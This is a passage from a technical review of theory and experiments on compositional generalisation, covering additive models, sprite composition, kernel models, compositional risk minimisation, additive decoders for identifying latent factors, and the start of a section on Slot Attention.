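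The restriction to additive models is essential. Dong and Ma also prove that an ordinary network with one hidden layer can be exactly right on every training input and arbitrarily wrong on inputs some distance away. Without further assumptions, a good fit to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on distant inputs, although training might never produce such a network. In a simulation where the true function was additive, they compared the summed outputs of two small networks with the output of a single larger network. Errors on the training distribution were nearly equal, at 0.00100 and 0.00105. On the shifted distribution they were 0.00118 for the additive pair and 0.01235 for the single network.

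The guarantee can become useless if the true function departs even slightly from additivity. Let $\epsilon$ be the squared error of the best additive model, averaged over the training and test distributions. The test error is then at most $(8\tau + 4)\epsilon$ plus $4\tau$ times the training error. With $\tau = 9$, that is $76\epsilon$ plus 36 times the training error. Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as "stylized". *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift* also studies predictors of the form $f(x) + g(y)$, and shows that they are more robust when most of the shift is in the factor with the simpler function.

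### Components and a known way of combining them

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, went beyond sums. Their main example is a picture of two sprites, which are small flat shapes, each with its own position, shape, size and colour. A program draws each sprite on a separate canvas and then lays one canvas over the other. In general, they write an image as

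$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the block of latents for component $k$, the component function $\varphi_k$ turns that block into an intermediate image, and the composition function $C$ combines the intermediate images. Any function can be written in this form if $C$ computes all of it, so the restriction comes from requiring the model to use the same $C$ as the true process and learn only the component functions.

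The training set must meet two conditions. The first, compositional support, requires each component to take the same set of values in training as in the test. In the main example a component is a whole sprite, so each sprite must have appeared in every configuration of shape, colour, size and position. A training set with no blue pills fails this condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. The theorem does cover a blue pill beside a red cube if each has appeared beside other objects.

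The second condition, sufficient support, requires the training pictures to reveal every part of every component. For each value of $z_k$, there must be a finite set $P'$ of training points with that value for which

$$\operatorname{rank} \sum_{p \in P'} \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\big(\varphi(p)\big) = M$$

The derivative measures how each pixel of the final picture changes with each pixel of the component's image, and $M$ is the number of values in that image. If the rank is lower than $M$, some change to the component's image would not affect these training pictures.

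The theorem then guarantees that a model which matches the true process on the whole training support also matches it on the test support. It makes four assumptions:

- The composition function and the component functions, true and learned, are differentiable and satisfy some further smoothness conditions.
- The training set has compositional support.
- The training set has sufficient support.
- At one training point, the learned component functions give the same intermediate images as the true ones.

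The proof resembles the three-combination argument, with derivatives in place of differences. If the picture is a plain sum, $f(z) = \varphi_1(z_1) + \varphi_2(z_2)$, then a small change to the first sprite alters the picture in the same way whatever the second sprite is:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1}(z_1, z_2) = \frac{d \varphi_1}{d z_1}(z_1)$$

The training pictures determine the left-hand side, and every value of $z_1$ occurs in at least one of them. This gives the derivative of $\varphi_1$ everywhere. Integrating it from the known starting point gives $\varphi_1$, and the same steps give $\varphi_2$. Both functions can then be evaluated at any pair of values.

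For other composition functions, the chain rule adds a factor:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k} \, \frac{\partial \varphi_k}{\partial z_k}$$

Isolating the last term requires inverting the term before it. Sufficient support makes this possible by pooling several training pictures. Only the proof uses these derivatives, and the network trains on pictures in the usual way. Strictly, the argument applies only to factors that vary smoothly, such as position. The sprite experiments also include shape, which has no derivative because it jumps from square to triangle.

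### Why occlusion requires more varied training pictures

When one sprite hides part of another, the picture is no longer a sum. Take a pixel that the front sprite covers in position $a$ but not in position $a'$. The front sprite is white, with a brightness of 255. The back sprite misses the pixel in configuration $b$, which leaves it black, and covers it in grey, with a brightness of 100, in configuration $b'$. The three training pictures have these values at the pixel:

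$$f(a,b) = 255, \qquad f(a,b') = 255, \qquad f(a',b) = 0$$

The additive rule predicts $0 + 255 - 255 = 0$ for the fourth, but the correct value is 100. Knowing the exact rule for overlaying sprites would not help, because the front sprite hides the grey in the only training picture where the back sprite is in configuration $b'$. The training set needs another picture with the back sprite in that configuration and the front sprite not covering the grey.

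The rank condition expresses the same requirement. Changing a hidden pixel of the back sprite doesn't change the picture, so that pixel's column of the derivative is zero. The sum over several pictures can still have full rank if every pixel of the back sprite is visible in at least one of them.

Occlusion affects which training sets are wide enough. In what Wiedemer and colleagues call an orthogonal set, one sprite stays in a base configuration while the other varies. If the front sprite always sits in the bottom left corner while the back one varies, it always hides the same pixels. The group therefore used two base configurations for the front sprite, which cover different parts of the picture. In a diagonal set, the two sprites always have similar latents, so they tend to overlap. The latents must be allowed to differ enough for the front sprite to move clear of the back one. The group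 calculated that this requires a diagonal band of width 0.2, and also tested a width of 0.1, which is too narrow.

### Tests with two sprites

To test the theorem, the group trained networks to draw sprite images from the true latents, with 100,000 training images and five random seeds per experiment. The compositional network has a separate drawing network for each sprite and combines their outputs with a fixed, slightly softened overlay. The monolithic network takes all the latents at once and has about the same number of parameters. The table gives R² for the region covered by training and for the whole space of combinations.

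| Training set | Network | Training region | Whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole space | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random, whole space | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Orthogonal | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Orthogonal | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Diagonal, wide enough | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Orthogonal, with a gap | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Diagonal, too narrow | Compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |
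| Orthogonal | Compositional, transparent layers | 0.984 | 0.979 |

The monolithic network could draw every combination when its training set covered the whole space, so a lack of capacity does not explain its failure on the orthogonal set. Its score there, −0.500, is worse than it would have got by always drawing the average picture. The compositional network scored 0.951, but it had a large advantage because its design already specified which latents belong to which sprite and how sprites overlap. The experiment shows how much this knowledge helps, but not whether a network could learn it from data.

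In the gap experiment, some sprite positions never occurred in training, which breaks compositional support. The overall score fell only to 0.895 because most of the space was unaffected, and the errors concentrated where positions were missing. The narrow diagonal breaks sufficient support. Networks trained on it scored 0.589 on average, but scores varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.28). These networks also fitted their training region less well, so hidden pixels may not account for the whole drop.

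The last row is for a different composition function, in which each component has an opacity as well as a colour at every pixel. Where the opacity is zero, changing the colour has no effect on the picture. Most of a sprite's canvas is transparent, so the rank condition fails for every possible training set. Yet this network drew new combinations more accurately than any other in the table. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, as Wiedemer and colleagues point out. The experiments also did not use the starting point that the fourth assumption requires.

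In another test, the components were the rotation, colour and blur of a single square rather than whole objects. They were combined by convolution, an operation that slides a filter over an image. A strong blur turns the square into a round smudge that looks the same at any angle. When training showed different rotations only under strong blur, the network learned colour but not rotation. Its error on new combinations was 0.0039, compared with 0.0023 when the training set had sufficient support.

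The theorem could cover the blue pill in a similar way. If one component draws the object's outline and the other supplies its colour, the composition function can fill the outline with the colour, and red pills and blue cubes show all the necessary values. But someone would have to know this function and build it into the network, and the standard autoencoders in the pill test had no such function built in.

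The group's test on CLEVR scenes of three solids gave weaker support for the theorem. When trained on an orthogonal set of 4,523 images, the compositional network scored an R² of 0.676 on images similar to the training set and 0.632 on new combinations. With a gap in the training values, the scores were 0.560 and 0.345. The small drop with the orthogonal set fits the theorem, but the network's output images were poor even in the training region. The theorem assumes a perfect fit and, unlike Dong and Ma's bounds, does not limit the error when the fit is imperfect.

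### Ordinary learning that ends up additive

Both of these results are for models with the right structure built in. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied how a learner without this restriction handles new combinations. They analysed kernel models, which keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this under some conditions. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share, so a red pill is as similar to a red cube as to a blue pill.

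For two factors, they prove that the model's output on a training combination has the form

$$f(z_1,z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

while on an unseen combination it is only $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$. The last term allows the model to fit any training set, but it is missing for pairs that never occurred. With more than two factors, the model can also use terms for smaller combinations that it has seen. In the Shapes3D test by Schott and colleagues, training covered every pair and triple of values from the four restricted factors, so a model of this kind would have had many such terms available.

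A kernel model can therefore generalise to new pairs only if the correct answer is additive, and some simple tasks are not. Suppose that items A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must give a positive output if two items belong together and a negative output otherwise. If it has seen none of the four pairs below, additivity forces

$$f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C)$$

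Only the two pairs on the left belong together, so no additive function can classify all four correctly. The same limit applies to drawing a spot at a given point. The decoders of Liang and colleagues were not kernel models, but their overlaid pictures for unseen positions have the additive form that this theorem predicts.

Even when the correct answer is additive, the model can get it wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one such failure a memorisation leak. In their example, each input has two components that stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and the model must output the sum. Training includes every pair in which at least one component belongs to a chosen set of $p$ numbers. If the chosen numbers and the full set both average zero, the output for a new pair is $m(v_1+v_2)$, where

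$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

$S$ measures how strongly the features represent each component by itself. It reaches its maximum of 1/2 when no feature represents the pair as a whole. If $S = 0.4$ and every training pair includes a zero, then $p = 1$ and $m = 2/3$, so the model outputs 4 when the correct sum is 6. With five chosen numbers, $m$ rises to 0.91.

The shrinkage occurs because gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, and these weights split each answer between features for single components and features for pairs. The pair features don't help with a new pair, and the contributions of the single-component features add up to too little. Models that are additive by design avoid this because they have no pair features.

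The other failure is a shortcut bias, which Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate with a task that has a context and two features. Each feature belongs to category 1 or 2, and the context determines which feature's category is correct. The hardest version leaves out every case where the first feature belongs to category 2 and the second to category 1. A rule that ignores the features and answers 1 in the first context and 2 in the second is correct for two thirds of the remaining data, but always wrong on the withheld cases. The additive theory allows a correct solution, but a kernel model's features determine whether it learns that solution or the shortcut. Each model scored either 100% or 0%. When training included more of the feature combinations, the shortcut worked in only 9/16 of training cases and far more models succeeded.

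The group checked these predictions on image networks that learn their own features. The inputs were pairs of handwritten digits for the convolutional networks and pairs of small photographs for the ResNets and vision transformers. On the addition task, the answers for new combinations shrank towards zero in proportion to the correct sum. The shrinkage was weaker when training covered more combinations and when the two digits were further apart, which made the convolutional networks represent them more separately. On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest. The match with the predictions is qualitative, since the theory does not bound the errors of networks whose features change during training.

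### Classifiers that add energies

Classifiers can use the identity without any assumption that pixels add. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that the images $x$ for a combination $z = (z_1,\dots,z_m)$ follow an additive energy distribution:

$$p(x|z) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{Z}(z)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\Big)$$

Each energy $E_i$ is low when the image fits the value $z_i$, and $\mathbb{Z}(z)$ scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The sum is now in the logarithm of the probability, so for two factors

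$$\log p(x|a',b') = \log p(x|a',b) + \log p(x|a,b') - \log p(x|a,b) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant does not depend on the image. Taking the gradient with respect to $x$ turns this into the rule for adding diffusion scores.

Their running example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. If water birds on land are missing from training, the other three combinations determine what such pictures look like. With more factors, the combinations that the training data determine in this way form what they call the discrete affine hull. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each value present. The hull contains every combination whose list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that may be negative but add up to 1. For two factors, it contains every possible combination exactly when the graph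 of Dong and Ma is connected.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model of this form which has learned the exact distribution for every training combination also has the right one throughout the hull, and that no such guarantee is possible outside it. They also prove that the hull grows quickly. With $m$ factors of $d$ values each, a random sample of

$$2c\,(md + d\log d)$$

combinations is enough to reach all $d^m$ with a probability above $1 - 1/c$, if $d$ is large enough. For six factors with ten values each and a 90% probability, the formula gives about 1,660 out of a million. A carefully chosen set could do it with 55.

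Calculating $\mathbb{Z}(z)$ is usually infeasible for images, so the method trains a classifier instead. An ordinary classifier learns to give unseen combinations a probability of zero. In compositional risk minimisation, the classifier's score for a combination is the sum of one term per factor, plus a correction that it learns for each training combination. A second step uses the training images to calculate corrections for the unseen combinations, and treats all combinations as equally likely in the test. Without the calculated corrections, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 55.7%.

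The researchers removed one combination at a time from the training and validation data of several standard datasets. The table gives accuracy on each classifier's worst group, averaged over the removed combinations. Logit correction is an earlier method that adjusts a classifier's scores for how common each combination is in training. MetaShift and NICO++ are two more photograph collections. NICO++ already lacked some combinations, so the researchers left its training set unchanged.

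| Dataset | Ordinary training | Logit correction | Compositional risk minimisation | Same method, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 35.3% | 40.3% | 39.0% |

The clearest gain is on CelebA, where the best competing method, which trains directly for the worst group, reached 67.8%. Increasing the number of CelebA attributes from two to five widened the lead over the runner-up from 14 to 28.9 percentage points. The advantage on NICO++ is about as large as the variation between runs.

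Mahajan and colleagues consider additive energies much more flexible than additive pixels, because each combination can produce many different images. How much this helps depends on the images. Suppose that every picture of a combination is one fixed rendering $f(z)$ plus equal Gaussian noise on each pixel. Up to scale, its energy is

$$\|x - f(z)\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot f(z) + \|f(z)\|^2$$

Only the middle term depends on both the image and the combination of factors, so the energies add across factors only if the renderings add too. A noisy image of a blue pill in a fixed room would therefore violate the assumption of additive energies, just as a clean one violates the assumption of additive pixels. Photographs of land birds over water vary far more, and the accuracies above are indirect evidence that the assumption of additive energies is close enough to be useful for them.

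The method also needs a label for every attribute of every training image. All the classifiers started from pretrained networks, so the combinations removed from the final training data may have occurred in the pretraining data.

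## Proofs for additive decoders that must discover the factors

The proofs so far require someone to supply the true factor values. An autoencoder trained on unlabelled images has to find the factors before it can recombine them. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that, under certain conditions, restricting the decoder to be additive makes both possible.

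### Why unlabelled images do not fix the latents

Let the true decoder $f$ turn latents $z$ into an image $x = f(z)$, and let $v$ be any invertible map from the latent space to itself. A rival model can use

$$\hat f = f \circ v, \qquad \hat z = v^{-1}(z)$$

The model $\hat f$ produces exactly the same images as $f$, because $\hat f(\hat z) = f(v(v^{-1}(z))) = f(z)$. Collecting more images doesn't help distinguish the two models, since they agree on all of them.

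Suppose a set of pictures shows a blue ball and a red ball that move up and down, with heights $z_1$ and $z_2$ between 0 and 1. An autoencoder could use the average height $s = (z_1+z_2)/2$ and half the difference $d = (z_1-z_2)/2$ as its latents and still reproduce every picture. The value $s = 0.9$ occurs when both balls are at 0.9, and $d = 0.4$ occurs when they are at 0.9 and 0.1. Combining these two values gives heights of 1.3 and 0.5, which puts the blue ball outside the picture, even though each value occurs in the original set.

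Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that assuming the factors vary independently is not enough to identify them when the decoder is nonlinear. Lachapelle and colleagues restrict the decoder instead of adding extra information, such as the order of video frames. The rival $f \circ v$ then counts only if it belongs to the same restricted class, and they aim for a class so narrow that only harmless maps $v$ remain. This lets them assume very little about how the latents are distributed. For example, the height of one ball may depend on the height of the other.

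### Additive decoders and block disentanglement

An additive decoder divides the latents into blocks, draws one image from each block, and adds the images:

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

Here $z_B$ contains the latents in block $B$, and the block decoder $f^{(B)}$ receives only these latents. For two balls on a black background, one block decoder can draw the blue ball and the other the red ball. If a ball moves both vertically and sideways, its two coordinates must share a block, because a picture of the ball is not the sum of one picture that depends only on its column and another that depends only on its row.

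Additivity has an equivalent form in terms of derivatives. For a twice-differentiable decoder defined on the whole latent space, it holds exactly when

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j} = 0$$

for every pair of latents in different blocks. Moving the blue ball must change the picture in the same way wherever the red ball is. Other researchers had already found that a training penalty on these mixed derivatives could help to disentangle factors, but had no proof of why. Lachapelle and colleagues offer their theorems as an explanation.

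Let $v = f^{-1} \circ \hat f$ be the map from the learned latents to the true ones. A learned decoder is block-disentangled if, under $v$, each true block depends on exactly one learned block, and a different one for each true block. The order of the blocks doesn't matter, and latents within a block may stay mixed. For images of two balls, a block-disentangled model could describe one ball's position by two diagonal coordinates, as long as neither coordinate carries information about the other ball.

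The theorems assume that the true process is additive, with the same division into blocks as the model, and that the model has the right number of latents. The true decoder must be smooth and have a smooth inverse. The training support must also have no isolated values, which excludes discrete factors such as shape but allows continuous ones such as position, size and hue.

### How additivity separates the blocks

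Lachapelle and colleagues first prove that the blocks separate in the neighbourhood of each training point. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly, with an additive decoder and a continuous encoder. For the two balls that only move up and down, perfect reconstruction gives

$$f_1(v_1(\hat z)) + f_2(v_2(\hat z)) = \hat f_1(\hat z_1) + \hat f_2(\hat z_2)$$

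where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true heights as functions of both learned latents. Now differentiate with respect to $\hat z_1$ and then $\hat z_2$. The right-hand side disappears, because neither of its terms contains both latents. The left-hand side becomes

$$f_1'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial \hat z_1 \partial \hat z_2} + f_1''\,\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial \hat z_1}\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial \hat z_2} + f_2'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_2}{\partial \hat z_1 \partial \hat z_2} + f_2''\,\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial \hat z_1}\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial \hat z_2} = 0$$

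Each of $f_1'$, $f_1''$, $f_2'$ and $f_2''$ is a list with one number per pixel value, while the quantities that multiply them are single numbers. If the four lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, all four multipliers must be zero. In particular,

$$\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial \hat z_1}\,\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial \hat z_2} = 0$$

so at any given point, the height of the blue ball responds to at most one learned latent. The same is true of the red ball, and because $v$ is invertible, the two heights cannot both respond to the same latent.

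The required independence is called sufficient nonlinearity. In general it concerns all the first derivatives of the true decoder and all the second derivatives within each block. With $d_z$ latents in total and $|B|$ latents in block $B$, their number is

$$q = d_z + \sum_B \frac{|B|(|B|+1)}{2}$$

Two balls that move in two dimensions have four latents, which give four first derivatives. Each ball adds three second derivatives: one for horizontal movement, one for vertical movement and one for the two together. This makes $4 + 3 + 3 = 10$ derivatives. For a 64 × 64-pixel colour image, each derivative is a column of $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers, and the ten columns must be linearly independent at every training point.

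Ten columns can be independent only if each has at least ten entries, and an image provides far more. This makes independence likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lachapelle and colleagues checked it numerically for smooth images of two balls moving up and down, a case with four columns. They scaled each column to length 1 and calculated the volume the columns span, which is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if they are dependent. The lowest volume found was about 0.97.

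A linear decoder fails the condition however many pixels there are. Suppose that the balls stay still and only their brightnesses $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are pictures of each ball at full brightness, then

$$x = z_1 p_1 + z_2 p_2 = s\,(p_1 + p_2) + d\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

with $s$ and $d$ defined as before. Both forms are additive and both reproduce every picture perfectly, but in the second, each latent changes both balls. The proof breaks down because all the second derivatives are zero. Position is different because moving a ball affects different pixels at each height. Adding brightness as a third latent for a moving ball would violate the condition too, since brightness still has a second derivative of zero.

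### From local to global separation

Theorem 1 allows the blocks to change roles from one part of the training set to another. If the training pictures showed either both balls low or both balls high, with nothing in between, the first learned latent might follow the blue ball in the low pictures and the red ball in the high ones. Theorem 2 therefore assumes that the training support is path-connected, meaning that any training scene can change gradually into any other without leaving the support. The derivatives of $v$ change continuously along such a path, so the blocks could switch roles only by passing through a point where $v$ is not invertible, and there is no such point.

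A fixed assignment of blocks is still not quite enough. Suppose the training support is shaped like a U, with the blue ball's height on the horizontal axis and the red ball's height on the vertical axis. Within each arm, the learned latent for the red ball might depend on the red ball's height alone. But how it depends on that height could differ between the arms, because no horizontal path inside the support joins them. The latent would then carry some information about which arm the scene is in, and so about the blue ball's height.

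To exclude this, Theorem 2 also assumes that the block decoders are injective, which means that two different block values never produce the same image. Integrating the derivatives along a path gives

$$\hat f^{(B)}(\hat z_B) = f^{(\pi(B))}\big(v_{\pi(B)}(\hat z)\big) + c^{(B)}$$

where $\pi(B)$ is the true block that matches learned block $B$, and $c^{(B)}$ is a constant image. The left-hand side depends only on the learned block. If the same learned value could stand for two heights of the red ball, the true block decoder would have to draw the same image for both heights, which injectivity forbids. The true block therefore depends on the learned block alone, throughout the training support.

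The constant images add up to zero. In the experiments they appeared as faint marks in the separate images of the two balls, and they vanished when the decoder added the images together.

### From separated blocks to unseen scenes

The result on new combinations, Corollary 3, follows almost immediately. Let $\mathcal{Z}_B$ be the set of values that block $B$ takes somewhere in training. The Cartesian-product extension of the training support contains every combination of these values:

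$$\mathrm{CPE}(\mathcal{Z}) = \prod_B \mathcal{Z}_B$$

Suppose the training set leaves out every picture with both balls in the upper half. The remaining pairs of heights form an L-shaped region. Each ball still appears at every height, so the extension is the whole square, including the missing quarter.

The equation from Theorem 2 holds for every block value that occurs in training. Every point in the extension consists of such values, so adding the equation over the blocks gives

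$$\hat f(\hat z) = f(\bar v(\hat z))$$

for all of them, where $\bar v$ translates each learned block separately into the matching true block. The learned decoder draws exactly what the true one would. This is the three-combination rule again, but now the model has found the factors itself.

Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation. It recombines whole blocks, so it would cover two familiar objects together in an arrangement absent from the training data. It does not recombine values within a block. If a ball has appeared only at the top left and the bottom right, the corollary does not cover the same ball at the bottom left. It also does not cover the withheld pill colours, even if shape were a continuous factor, because an object's shape and colour belong to the same block.

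Lachapelle and colleagues stress that disentanglement alone would not give this result. A decoder could draw both balls correctly everywhere in the L but produce a blank image in the missing quarter. It would still count as perfectly disentangled, because the definition covers only the training support, where the decoder makes no errors. An additive decoder cannot fail this way, because it draws a new combination by adding a blue ball and a red ball that it already draws correctly. The need for more than disentanglement fits the earlier experiments in which decoders received the true factor values and still failed on new combinations.

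The group expect that other restrictions on the decoder would lead to other kinds of extrapolation. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) looks for a more general criterion. In its framework, two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on a new condition exactly when certain identities that hold for the observed conditions hold for the new one too.

### Tests with two moving balls

To test the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one that receives all the latents at once. They paired both with the same type of encoder and trained them only to reconstruct images. The additive decoder had a full copy of the ordinary network for each ball, so it was roughly twice as large. They trained every model with ten random seeds.

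For the main test, they fixed each ball's horizontal position and trained on 20,000 images from the L-shaped set. To score the latents, they matched each ball's true height to a different learned latent, averaged the absolute rank correlations and multiplied by 100. For balls that also moved sideways, they used regression trees to predict each ball's position from a learned block of latents and averaged the R² values.

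| Test | Image error, ordinary | Image error, additive | Matching score, ordinary | Matching score, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heights only, inside the training support | 0.06 | 0.06 | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights only, both balls high | 0.18 | 0.11 | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Two dimensions, independent positions | 0.02 | 0.03 | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Two dimensions, dependent positions | 0.02 | 0.01 | 78.1 | 99.9 |

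Inside the training support, the two decoders reproduced the images equally well but learned very different latents. A score of 70.6 is worse than it looks, because latents that stored the average and difference of the heights would score about 70 if the heights were independent.

The matching score measures the encoder's outputs, so it does not directly test the corollary. The ordinary model scored about the same inside and outside the training support, although its image error was three times as high outside. For a more direct test, the group combined learned latent values into a grid and gave each combination to the decoder. In the median run, the additive decoder drew images with both balls high. The ordinary decoder did not draw these images well even in its best run.

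The additive model failed completely in some runs, which its averages do not show. With the L-shaped set, most runs recovered the heights almost perfectly, but a few failed badly. In the worst, the learned latents fell into disconnected regions although the true support was connected, and the decoder could not extrapolate. Perfect reconstruction would have ruled out the disconnected regions, because $v$ would then preserve connectedness. In the worst two-dimensional run with independent positions, the decoder drew only one of the balls. The theorems assume zero reconstruction error and give no bound for small errors, so they do not establish how good a fit has to be.

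In the two-dimensional tests, the group removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other. The ordinary decoder has no blocks, so the group tried every way of dividing its four latents into pairs and kept the best score, but it still did much worse. In the dependent version, the position of the first ball determined whether the second was in the top left or bottom right quarter of the picture. The two parts of this training set meet only where the second ball is exactly in the centre, so the set barely satisfies the connectedness condition. It still produced the highest score. The group did not report results on unseen combinations for either two-dimensional dataset.

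They also tested a disconnected support, in which the second ball was always in the bottom quarter or the top quarter of the range. The additive model's matching score fell to 69.5. The group take this as evidence that connectedness matters, but in the median run, each latent still followed only one ball. The score was low because the second latent did not rise steadily with the height of its ball. When heights come in two separate ranges, a latent can rise with height in one range, fall in the other, and still identify every height, so the low score may reflect the measure more than a failure to separate the balls. The group were also surprised that the model could generate images with both balls high, but under the sampling rule they describe, the training set already included such images.

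### Occlusion

Additive decoders cannot draw one object in front of another. Take a pixel where the back ball has a brightness of 0.6 and the front ball 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and the background is 0. An additive decoder that draws each ball correctly on its own must give

$$0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$$

where they overlap. The true value is 0.8, because only the front ball is visible. The back ball hasn't moved, so its block has the same value as before, and its block decoder still adds 0.6.

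Training on overlapping balls does not solve the problem, because the theorems require perfect reconstruction and an additive decoder cannot reconstruct these images perfectly. Suppose the pixel shows the background, the back ball alone, the front ball alone, and the overlap equally often. The correct values are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, but the additive decoder with the lowest squared error would output 0.15, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.95, which is wrong by 0.15 in every case.

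This problem could not arise in the main experiment, because the balls moved in separate columns. Most object-based networks in use avoid it with masks that assign each pixel to an object, but this makes their decoders non-additive. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge the gap but suggest that the simpler additive decoders may still help explain why such networks separate objects without labels.

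The results also apply if the image is a known, invertible function of a sum. For example, if two coloured filters let through 50% and 40% of the light, together they let through 20%, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. This does not work for opaque objects, because no transformation of the pixel can recover the brightness of a hidden object.

The group also published a summary, *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, on the website of their research institute, Mila. In it, they name the extension to masked images as an open problem, because the proof by Wiedemer and colleagues covers such images only when the true latents are given.

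Later work relaxed the additivity requirement. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) allows some interaction between blocks. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, treat additivity as one of several ways factors can act independently on an image. They confirm that additivity generally excludes partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, and allows transparency only if the colours add exactly.

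One of their alternatives lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, provided that neither affects every pixel the other does. This permits partial occlusion but not, for example, an object visible only through its reflection in another. The proof for this case also requires the learned decoder to be at least as sparse as the true one, so its latents must affect no more pixels in total. These theorems concern recovering the factors and guarantee nothing about unseen combinations.

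### Identical objects, impossible scenes and unknown blocks

The theorems also exclude scenes with two identical objects. If both balls are red, swapping their positions changes the latents but not the image, so the true decoder has no inverse. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge this limit and credit an earlier version of *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) for pointing it out.

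Identical objects also conflict with Theorem 1's assumption that the encoder is continuous. Suppose two identical red balls rotate half a turn around the point midway between them. The final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must give the same latents. But if each block of latents had followed its own ball throughout the rotation, the two blocks would have swapped values. The encoder's output must therefore jump at some point during the rotation.

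Mansouri and colleagues show that the problem also arises in practice. They tested an existing method that learns from pairs of images in which one property has changed by a known amount. When colour distinguished the balls, the method's latents correlated almost perfectly with the true ones. With randomly chosen colours, the correlation was at most $1/k$ for $k$ balls, or 0.25 for four. They solve this by first dividing each image into objects, then matching the objects between the two images, and only then separating each object's properties. This works on simple artificial images, but it needs the paired images and assumes that objects occupy separate pixels.

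Matthes and colleagues relax the condition itself, requiring only that nearby but different latents produce different images. Two identical balls in different places meet this requirement, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged but changes the latents by a large amount. Their theorems also concern only decoders, so they do not need a continuous encoder.

The Cartesian-product extension can contain impossible scenes too. Suppose a training set shows two solid balls on a line, at positions 1 and 2 in some images and at 2 and 1 in others. The extension then includes both balls at position 1, where they would overlap. The corollary guarantees plausible images only under the extra assumption that every combination in the extension is a possible scene. Lachapelle and colleagues accept that without this assumption, some of the new images may make no sense.

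Researchers must also choose the number of blocks and how many latents each contains. Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but restrict which images the decoder can produce. For example, a decoder that puts one ball's two coordinates in separate blocks cannot draw that ball correctly. A decoder with all the latents in a single block could produce any image, but the theorems would guarantee nothing useful about it. Lachapelle and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the division from data. Their theory also assumes a fixed number of objects, while many object-based networks can handle a varying number.

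Matthes and colleagues also partly relax this requirement. They prove that if an additive model has fewer blocks than there are true factors, each factor still ends up in only one block, at least locally. For example, a model with two blocks for three balls would put two balls in one block without splitting any ball between blocks. The proof requires that no factor can itself be divided into independent parts. It also replaces sufficient nonlinearity with a slightly weaker condition, which does not require the second derivatives within a block to be independent of one another.

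### What remains for the encoder

Corollary 3 covers only the decoder. Given the right latents, an additive decoder can draw both balls high, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the encoder will find those latents from such a picture. In its summary, Mila calls solving this problem an important next step and mentions a possible remedy, an extra training loss that makes the encoder consistent with the decoder on new combinations.

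Searching for an image's latents by inverting the decoder, instead of relying on the encoder, also works better when the decoder uses slots. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* compared a slot-based decoder with one that receives a single undivided vector, on images of objects against varied backgrounds. After 750 search steps, recognition of unseen combinations had improved considerably more with the slot-based decoder.

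## Proofs and tests for whole object-based autoencoders

The theorems on additive decoders gave no guarantee for the encoder. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved that both the encoder and the decoder generalise compositionally under certain conditions. They tested the conditions on Slot Attention, a popular network that divides pictures into objects without labels.

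### How Slot Attention works

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020), a convolutional network turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors and adds information about each vector's position. Slot Attention then sorts these features into slots. It draws the slots' starting values at random from a single bell curve, whose mean and spread the network learns, and refines them in three rounds.

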